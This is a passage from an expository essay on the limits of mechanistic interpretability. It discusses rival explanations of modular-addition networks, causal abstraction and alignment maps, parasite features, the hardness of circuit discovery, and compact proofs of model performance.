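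Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that supposed clock networks also add arrows. They examined two networks that Zhong's group had published, one of each kind. In both, more than 99% of the variation in the first-layer units that share a frequency lay in a flat disc, as one would expect from adding arrows. Statistics from at least 703 other networks showed the same pattern. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, kept both angles, which gives the shape of a doughnut's surface.

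Some of the same researchers had proposed a more general description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They describe all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the options to a group of plausible answers, and only the right answer is in every group.

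Percentages of variation explained, like those that supported the original account, can't always distinguish between such rival explanations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested this on artificial data made to follow either the clock method or the pizza method. Each method's formulae explained 81% of the variation in data that followed only the other method. The paper's own networks, which learned addition on a 31-hour clock, did not count as pizza networks on the measure that Zhong's group devised. They still may not be clock networks, because a doughnut network would probably not count as a pizza network either.

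Later accounts keep the circles, the handful of frequencies and the final sum of cosines, but differ on how the network gets from the circles to the sum. Optimists can fairly say that each new account is as easy to understand as the last. But it is worrying that specialists were still arguing about this step more than two years later, in a network that only adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a similar case, in which two groups published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same small model.

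### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Modular addition tests whether people can recognise an algorithm mathematicians already knew. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Schut and colleagues asked whether people can learn something new from a network. They used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it chose from worse ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that seemed absent from human games and that a second, weaker network could learn from examples.

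Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. So some concepts that AlphaZero uses and people didn't know can be taught, at least to the best players in the world.

Four players are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. A more serious limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, this selection would probably have excluded them, so the study can't show that there are few of them. The grandmasters also learned from examples which moves to look for, but not how the network works out those moves, so this isn't a causal-mechanistic explanation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

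### Computations without a describable mechanism

In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram gave a reason to expect attempts to explain trained networks to fail. He built systems simple enough to print on a page, made of cells that each follow one of a few simple rules. He trained them by changing rules at random and keeping the changes that didn't make the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that survives for a set number of steps and then dies out. The training often worked. Every cell of the successful systems is visible, but he couldn't find a method in them that could be described, only intricate patterns that happened to give the right result.

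Wolfram thinks that simple rules can produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, much of it computationally irreducible, and that training in general picks out whatever happens to perform the task. On this view, nothing in the process favours a computation that people can describe, so there may be no better explanation of how a network recognises a cat than a step-by-step record of its computation.

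Modular addition shows that training sometimes finds a describable method. One possible reason is that some training procedures favour economical methods. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so puts methods that need large weights at a disadvantage. Their networks stopped memorising and learned the general method only with weight decay or something similar. Wolfram's procedure, by contrast, judged a system only by its results. But a method with small weights isn't necessarily one that people can follow, so the modular addition result answers him only in part.

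A network can also seem to have no describable method because researchers are using the wrong tool. After the success with addition, several groups studied networks that multiply on a clock face and found that they used every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the groups' choice of mathematical transform, which suits addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and researchers can see that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

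A 7-hour clock shows how. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 on this clock:

| Power | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents 2 and 3 and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 12 − 7 = 5. A network that has learned the exponents can multiply by using the circle method for addition.

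Failure to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists, and Wolfram's systems might make sense under a description nobody has tried. This is hard to rule out, just as one usually can't prove that no short law describes a set of data. However, it helps to know what kind of mechanism to look for. Mathematicians knew about exponents long before anyone trained a network to multiply, but nobody has a textbook method for telling whether a sentence is sarcastic, so researchers looking for one inside a language model don't know what they are looking for.

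### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a network contains a small, understandable circuit, finding it may take too long. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). One of their problems is, slightly simplified:

Given a network, an input and a number n, is there a part of the network with at most n units that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?

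The two-unit network described earlier outputs A's activation minus twice B's, where A computes x − 1 and B computes x − 3. For an input of 2, B is off and A alone produces the output of 1. For an input of 4, the output is again 1, but A alone would give 3 and B alone −2, so the circuit must include both.

With two units there are only four combinations to try. The hidden layer of the modular addition network has 512 units, which gives about 10^154 combinations. Adolfi and his colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but a fast method for finding one in every network would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder, because just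 checking a proposed circuit may require comparing it with the network on a huge number of inputs.

These results are about the worst case. If most computer scientists are right, no quick method works on every network, but training may never produce the networks where such methods fail. Trained networks could be easier because training leaves patterns in them, as it did with the five frequencies, or they could be just as hard. The theorem doesn't settle which. Programs that solve NP-complete scheduling problems often do well on real timetables, and people learned this by trying them.

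Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest possible. They could switch off units one at a time, in any order, and stop just before the output first changes. The remaining circuit still gives the right output and contains at least one unit that it can't do without. Adolfi and his colleagues show that finding such a circuit is quick. But it may be far larger than necessary, and a circuit of 400 units would be hard for a person to understand.

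The hardness of finding a circuit also doesn't show that a network has no explanation people can understand. Hardness describes how much computation the search takes, so it can make "interpretable in principle" false only if that claim includes a limit on computation. Nor does finding a circuit guarantee that anyone will understand it. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations were periodic and guessed what that meant, without searching for the smallest set of units.

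### From small networks to large ones

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that such successes won't scale. They see large networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of weak interactions. If so, any explanation of a very large model that is short enough for a person to understand will leave out things that matter. They point out that years of work have produced few practical results, and recommend studying a model's overall representations instead, as psychologists study minds without following each neuron.

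One reply is that nobody needs a single explanation of the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A rough account may satisfy an engineer who wants to steer a model but not someone who has to guarantee its safety. This reply is sensible, but it falls short of the strong principle that people can understand everything important in a network, because a rough account may leave out the rare behaviour that a safety inspector cares about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that low-level explanations may be hard, or even impossible, to turn into high-level ones. If so, researchers could understand many circuits and still be unable to explain why the model refused a request.

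Whether findings from small networks carry over to large ones is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence that they do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reviews several studies which found that general-purpose language models also represent numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition. One of these, by Feucht and colleagues (2026), found that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, uses the same mechanism, addition in base 10, for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This surprised researchers because such models also represent the months on a circle with 12 positions, which would seem ideal for questions about months.

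Researchers could therefore recognise something in a large model that they had first learned to see in a tiny one. But they had expected separate mechanisms for calculating with months, weekdays and hours, and they were wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* also warns that a single label can suggest one self-contained mechanism when there are several interacting ones. Addition is also among the easiest things to look for in a language model, because the researcher knows the right answer to every sum and several ways to work it out.

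## Which mappings from network to algorithm count

Researchers who claim that a language model adds in base 10 have matched some of its activations to the steps of an algorithm. How much the claim means depends on which ways of matching they allow. Philosophers faced an earlier version of this problem when they tried to define what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to carry out a computation.

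### Computing rocks and walls

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces an early definition to a 1967 article by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Under this definition, an object carries out a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states so that both go through the same steps. In 1988 Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet, since every ordinary object meets it for every simple computation.

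Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock passes through physical states 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we label 1 and 3 as A, and 2 and 4 as B, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. No state ever needs two labels, because a rock constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings and so is never in exactly the same state twice. Labeling the same four states differently would give A, A, B, A. This is Russell's argument about formulae, with labels in place of coordinates.

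In the best-known example, from 1990, John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that being a computer isn't a physical property, and that things compute only relative to someone who interprets them as computing.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If a WordStar user had pressed K instead of J, a K would have appeared on the screen, but Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock actually went through. Chalmers saw that this reply isn't enough, because someone could add a clock to the rock, so that its states can't recur, and a dial whose settings start it on different histories, and then label every combination of time and setting.

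He therefore added a condition about structure. A computation's state usually has several parts, such as a computer's memory cells. Each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. If a patch of the wall stands for a letter in the document, changing the patch must change whatever depends on that letter, and nothing else. We have no reason to think that a wall meets this condition.

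### Swapping values inside a network

Causal abstraction is a more exact version of the same idea, and researchers can test it on neural networks because they can change any activation they like. Suppose a researcher changes some values inside a network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. She should get the same result if she translates the change first and then makes it in the algorithm:

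translate(run of the network with change i) = run of the algorithm with translate(i)

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every change i in a specified set.

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which is to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm stores whether a = b in one variable and whether c = d in another, then compares the two.

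Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does the task when the four items are 0s and 1s. Its first four units compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c, and replace negative results with zero. The first two units are therefore both 0 if a = b, and otherwise one of them is 1. The other two treat c and d in the same way. If s is the sum of the first two activations and t the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes

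|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)

and again replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 0, meaning yes, when s and t are equal, and 0.01, meaning no, when they differ.

To test whether the first two units stand for the variable "a = b", a researcher can run the network on one input and replace those two activations with the values they take on another input. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. On 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match, and the first two activations are 1 and 0. When she puts these values into the first run, s and t are both 1 and the answer changes to yes. The algorithm also gives yes when "a = b" is changed to false, because then neither pair matches.

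Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

Swaps can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. With 0s and 1s, (a = b) = (c = d) is true exactly when the number of 1s is even, and so is (a = c) = (b = d). A rival algorithm could therefore compare a with c, and b with d. But the network's first four units are all 0 for the input 0, 0, 0, 0, where a = c, and also for 1, 1, 0, 0, where a ≠ c, so they don't record whether a = c. If the network used the rival algorithm, swapping in activations from these two inputs would give different results. Because the activations are identical, the results must be the same.

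### Re-describing the activations

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables often don't have units of their own. Suppose the variables are p and q, and two units hold p + q and p − q. If the activations are 5 and 1, then p is 3 and q is 2. To replace q with 4, a researcher has to work out p and q, change q, and convert back, which gives activations of 7 and −1.

The function she uses to convert the activations to p and q is an alignment map. It must be invertible so that she can convert back. Researchers usually find such maps by distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only the map, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers therefore train the map to achieve high interchange intervention accuracy, and then use that same accuracy as evidence for the result.

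Even a simple re-description can change what a system appears to compute. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two internal parts. One records whether a = b, and the other computes the circuit's output directly from all four inputs. Neither part records whether c = d. But if a researcher defines a new variable that is true when the two parts agree, that variable is true exactly when c = d. In the new description, the circuit compares a with b and c with d, then checks whether the two results match, as the original algorithm does. The re-description is invertible and every change to one version has a counterpart in the other, so it satisfies the equation for causal abstraction. Whether the circuit "really" compares c with d depends on whether this re-description counts as fair.

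### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing if every invertible map is allowed. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including several made at once.

The assumptions are as follows:

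- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
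- The network gives the right answers.

The small network for 0s and 1s violates the second assumption, which is why the rival algorithm could not be mapped onto it. Language models are less likely to violate it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights loses no information, with probability 1, if its arithmetic is exact. Real computers round their numbers, so two activations that differ only in the hundredth decimal place would become the same. The theorem's "any algorithm" also covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network on every input.

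The proof puts the computation into the map. Each input gets a number, and the map replaces the activations an input produces with copies of that number. For example, input 17 might have no matching pair, and input 42 might have a = b but c ≠ d. The map turns their activations into (17, 17) and (42, 42). If a researcher runs the network on input 42 and swaps in the first number from input 17, the result is (17, 42), a combination that never occurs in a normal run.

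The designer of the map looks up both inputs to find out what the algorithm predicts. In input 17, a ≠ b, and in input 42, c ≠ d, so the algorithm predicts yes. He therefore designs the map to convert (17, 42) back into activations that make the rest of the network answer yes. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough of them for each combination to have its own. For another algorithm, he would use the same labels and change only where the map sends the new combinations. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

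The designer does all the comparing here. The network only keeps the inputs distinct in its early layers and is able to output both answers in its later ones. This resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock, except that it passes the counterfactual test, since the network responds correctly to every swap. It would fail Chalmers's structural condition if "separate parts" means separate units, because each new variable depends on the whole layer. But that strict reading would also rule out the map from the sum and difference of two units to p and q.

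### Aligning untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The first leaves the activations as they are and searches for the best units to swap. The second is linear and can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, so each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. The third is a small neural network, built to be invertible, that can also bend the space. Adding layers or units can make this non-linear map more powerful.

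One experiment used a three-layer network that had learned the hierarchical equality task with more than 99% accuracy. Each item was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy for the usual algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so whether the network appears to compare the pairs early and no longer represent the results by the third layer depends on the choice of map.

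The same method worked even on an untrained three-layer network with random weights, where the most powerful map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of more than 80%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually became as accurate as the most powerful one.

Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example is ABBA, because the names are Juana, Kristi, Kristi and then the correct answer, Juana.

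Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task, and models with 31 million and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size at 100% accuracy. They also aligned it with the fully trained small models, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

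Finding a map does not give an untrained model the ability to complete these sentences. If nobody swaps anything, converting the activations and converting them back leaves them unchanged, so the model gives the same useless answers as before. It names Juana only when a researcher intervenes through the map. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes these cases by requiring the network to do the task by itself. But that requirement does not help us choose between two algorithms for a task the network can do.

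The largest of these models began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Sutter and colleagues say this difference inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't give a formal reason for the preference. They also note that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even these may have learned part of the task.

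### Maps that exist and maps that training can find

Every kind of map failed for one algorithm for hierarchical equality. The algorithm copies the first item, a, into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step from that copy and the other three items. Interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing. The network may still use this algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues found signs that the activations encode a, and they suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

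The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Designing that map requires knowing how the network responds to every combination of labels, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. Training must find a map from a limited number of examples, and may fail even though one exists. A failed search therefore rules out an algorithm only for the kind of map, training procedure and data used.

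Successful searches are just as hard to interpret. The maps for untrained models did well on test examples they had not been trained on, so they can't have been mere look-up tables, though they failed when the test sentences contained new names. An eight-layer map is itself a neural network and can learn rules. When a powerful map matches a network to an algorithm, we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the map or the network has learned the algorithm.

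Geiger and colleagues think that such disputes about mappings are best studied together with generalization and prediction. They warn that lax standards for what counts as implementing an algorithm can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. One way to use their approach is to accept a minimal notion of implementation, which almost any map may satisfy, but expect a good explanation to also carry over to inputs that nobody used to construct the map. The table of labels in the proof fails this test because its designer has to look up each new input by hand. A map is more likely to pass if it is native to the network, meaning that it picks out quantities that the network's later layers use.

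This is also a reasonable answer to Putnam and Searle, because we can't use their labels to predict what the rock or the wall will do in the next second. But with trained maps, researchers need to choose the new inputs carefully, because a map that has itself learned the task may also handle inputs that resemble its training examples.

### The case for linear maps and its cost

The most common way to keep causal abstraction informative is to allow only linear maps. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along particular directions in the space of activations. If a direction separates singular from plural subjects, for example, a weighted sum of activations is enough to tell them apart, and a later unit can compute that sum in one step.

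Networks may not represent all information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that linear methods poorly capture how some networks store sequences and how some store the grammatical structure of sentences. If so, researchers who allow only linear maps will miss real mechanisms, but those who allow any map will find mechanisms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

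Researchers had a similar argument earlier about probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A powerful probe might compute the information itself, and a weak one might miss it. Researchers turned to causal abstraction partly because it tests how a network uses information, not just whether the information is present. But they never settled the argument about probes, and it recurred over which maps from network to algorithm to allow.

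### Parasite features

Even if we allow only linear maps, we can find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment. An English language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", so it must have a direction along which activations control whether the verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment then adds a neuron that is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every sentence.

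An alignment map can nevertheless make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb. Let g be the inert neuron's activation, and let n be the position along the verb direction, where negative values lead to "is" and positive values to "are". Suppose n is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The map defines two new variables, which (apart from a change of scale) amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees:

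u = g + n

v = n − g

| | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's u | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

Swapping u changes the verb because the map moves a difference from a neuron that has no effect on the output to a direction that does. So u only appears to carry the subject's gender to the verb. *Parasite Features* uses its title phrase for such a variable, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

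A rotation can do this only if the numbers happen to suit it. In the example, it turned a gap of 2 between the genders into a shift of 1 in n. If n had started at −2, the shift would have taken it only to −1, and the verb would still have been "is". Linear maps that can stretch as well as rotate don't have this limitation. In general, a swap of a single variable changes the activations h of the first input, the base, using those of the second, the source:

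h(new) = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w

Here r is the direction in which the map reads the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. For a rotation, r and w must be the same. A map that can stretch may read from one direction and write to another, and the change can be arbitrarily large.

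Sutter and colleagues prove two theorems about this. A suitable linear map always exists if the inputs form two groups far enough apart along the reading direction, compared with the spread within each group. A multiplier can then be large enough to flip the output when the base and source are in different groups, yet small enough to leave it unchanged when they are in the same group. A suitable rotation can also exist, but under stricter conditions, because rotations can't amplify the gap.

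### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

To test whether this happens in real models, the researchers trained maps to make a subject's gender control the verb in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. No sensible model of English would follow such a rule. They used rotations and slightly more flexible maps, which rotate the activations and then stretch only two of the new variables. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the more flexible maps had strong effects on unseen pairs across many layers, stronger than those of rotations.

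Results for two other models were mixed. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map shifted the odds towards the intended verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 and 13, so the extra flexibility didn't help. But the rule being tested was nonsensical, so a factor of 13 suggests that rotations can also produce misleading matches.

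Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so these parasites are harmless. The second experiment concerned a plausible mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and the developers of a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that it uses a variable to track whether to carry the one. This variable would be "carry" for 27 + 64 = 91 and "don't carry" for 18 + 11 = 29. If so, replacing the first value with the second while the model computes 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

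Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, which would change the answer by 10 when there is a carry. The more flexible maps succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the presence of a carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No algorithm for addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so the maps must have connected the presence of a carry to whatever direction moves the answer by the required amount. The success with 10 therefore isn't evidence that the model uses a carry variable, though in most circumstances researchers would have reported it as a discovery.

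They also removed the two dimensions that the successful map had used. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The model hardly needs these dimensions for addition, although Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also still store a carry variable in a form that no linear map can recover.

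Plotting the two dimensions is another way to recognise a parasite. For the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, sentences with singular subjects lie in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lie in the region where it outputs plural verbs. For the two parasites, the inputs separate along one diagonal, but the outputs change along the perpendicular one. The variable's normal values therefore don't affect the output, and only swaps push the activations far enough to change it.

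Researchers can disagree about which variables are parasites. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions in 2024, in which a swap works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway doesn't by itself make an explanation false. *Parasite Features* avoids that dispute by defining a parasite as a combination of two causally independent directions, but Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define inside a network. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but it is much harder to say what counts as unrelated for addition, where every digit of the answer depends on several digits of the input.

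### Several explanations of one network

A researcher who finds an algorithm that matches a network perfectly can't assume that this match is the only one. In a 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several different algorithms can align with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of it.

Some of this variety is harmless. One algorithm for hierarchical equality records whether a = b and whether c = d, while another records only whether a = b and does everything else in a single step. A network can match both, and the two accounts are compatible, because the second is a less detailed version of the first.

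The variety of possible mappings is a problem when two algorithms give conflicting descriptions of a network. If one has a variable for a = b and the other has a variable for a = c, they predict different results when a researcher swaps the corresponding activations. But if each algorithm has its own alignment map, the researcher makes a different swap for each, and both predictions may be correct. The experiments then can't distinguish the algorithms, and the choice depends on which map better describes the network.

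### What would settle the choice of maps

The most direct evidence about which maps to allow would be independent knowledge of how networks store information. If researchers knew that a model stored the order of two names along a single direction, they could allow only linear maps for that variable. But one of the main ways to find out how a model stores something is to look for it with alignment maps, and as Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a method can't easily test an answer it already assumes. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to believe storage is linear, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

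Networks whose algorithm is already known could provide an independent test of a kind of map. Geiger and colleagues' network for 0s and 1s is one example, because they chose every weight themselves. If a kind of map picks out the right algorithm in many such networks and rules out the wrong ones, that is some reason to trust it. This evidence is limited, because trained networks may store information quite differently from networks that people design.

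Even without that knowledge, a researcher can run controls before crediting a network with an algorithm, by repeating the search on an untrained copy or with a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. These controls test whether a class of maps would fit anything, in which case its fit gives no information. On the names task, the eight-layer maps fail this test because they score 100% even on untrained models, while linear maps score high only after training. For addition in Llama, though, the slightly more flexible linear maps also fail, because they can make a carry change the answer by 7 almost as easily as by the correct 10.

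## How short or cheap an explanation must be

A fair match between a network and an algorithm is of little use if the algorithm takes as long to describe as the network. Some researchers therefore try to measure how much an explanation saves, which depends on what it is compared with.

Suppose that a network takes 20 bits as its input and outputs a single bit. It has 2²⁰ possible inputs, so a complete list of its answers, called a truth table, has 1,048,576 bits. A researcher discovers that the network computes parity, which means that it outputs 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s. If the network gets some inputs wrong, she can say "it computes parity, except on these inputs" and list them. Naming an input takes 20 bits, so

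length of explanation = length of the rule + 20 × number of exceptions

If a short rule has ten exceptions, the explanation consists of the rule and 200 bits that list the exceptions. Once there are about 52,000 exceptions, or 5% of the inputs, the explanation is as long as the truth table.

The break-even point rises if she encodes the list more efficiently. Using 20 bits per exception also records the order of the list, which is unnecessary. A code that leaves out the order can list 52,000 exceptions in about 300,000 bits, less than a third of the table's length. With that code, the rule saves bits until the exceptions approach half of all inputs, when the network agrees with parity no more often than chance.

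The truth table is also a weak baseline, because the network's own program file is usually a much shorter description of the same answers. If the network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the file takes about 32,000 bits. A simple list of exceptions, at 20 bits each, reaches that length at 1,600 exceptions. Someone who cares about time would instead compare the work per input. The network needs about 1,000 multiplications, while finding the parity of 20 bits only takes counting the 1s.

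### Leaving out the exceptions

The researcher could also leave out the exceptions and accept that her explanation is sometimes wrong. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that simplification always introduces some error. Rao treats an explanation of a function f as another function g that approximates it, and measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. If g's shortest program is shorter than f's by more than a small constant, g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise, g's program would also compute f, and f would have a program shorter than its shortest, which is impossible.

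The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. For the network with ten exceptions, "it computes parity" is wrong on about one in 100,000 random inputs. Whether this matters depends on what happens on those inputs and whether someone might search for them. Rao therefore distinguishes the expected error, which averages over the inputs people actually use, from the worst-case error, which suits safety-critical systems. A teacher who uses the network to illustrate parity can ignore the ten exceptions, but a bank that uses it to check passwords can't, because a thief could exploit any one of them.

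The theorem also concerns the function a network computes, not its size. A network that correctly adds numbers modulo 113 may have a hundred thousand weights, but "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" describes its answers exactly. On Rao's definition this is a perfect explanation, although it doesn't distinguish a clock network from a pizza network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out short, exact explanations of large networks, unless the function they compute is itself complicated.

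Some functions are complicated throughout. For a random function, where a coin flip decides each answer, a counting argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% of the truth table's length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao uses this argument to claim the same of any explanation noticeably shorter than the table. That is too strong, because one could store 60% of the answers and guess the rest, which would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

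Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the calculation measures only the size of a lookup table. It divides the space of inputs into small cells and stores one value for each, so a 784-pixel image with ten levels of brightness per pixel needs 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Some smooth functions have much shorter explanations, such as the one-line formula for the average brightness of those pixels.

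### Shorter proofs

An explanation can also save the work of checking a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers worked out how one of the transformers did this and confirmed that the others were similar. The attention stage gives each number about 3.4 times the weight it gives a number that is smaller by one, and the network copies the numbers in proportion to these weights. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, 50 gets about 77% of the weight.

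They then asked how little computation it takes to prove that a network is accurate. The first part of each proof is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second part is a record of running that calculation on one network's weights, and it makes up nearly all of the proof. They therefore measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

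| Method | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, assuming the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |

The method in the middle row relies on how attention mixes numbers. To cover the input 50, 20, 7, 31, it checks simpler inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, which keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one of the others. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. The method in the bottom row also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

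Each additional piece of understanding shortens the proof but weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. That number is about a billion for the top row, 16,000 for the middle and 8,000 for the bottom. They also found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

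They call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one task and a one-layer design, and 100 of their 102 proof methods are variants of one another. The proofs didn't lead to any strikingly new insights about the networks, either. Still, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can score the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation, no matter how someone found it.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and shift the output by about 0.1. Unless a proof rules out that they all point the same way, it must allow for a shift of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several stages of the calculation separately, the worst-case error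 was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

### Counting surprise

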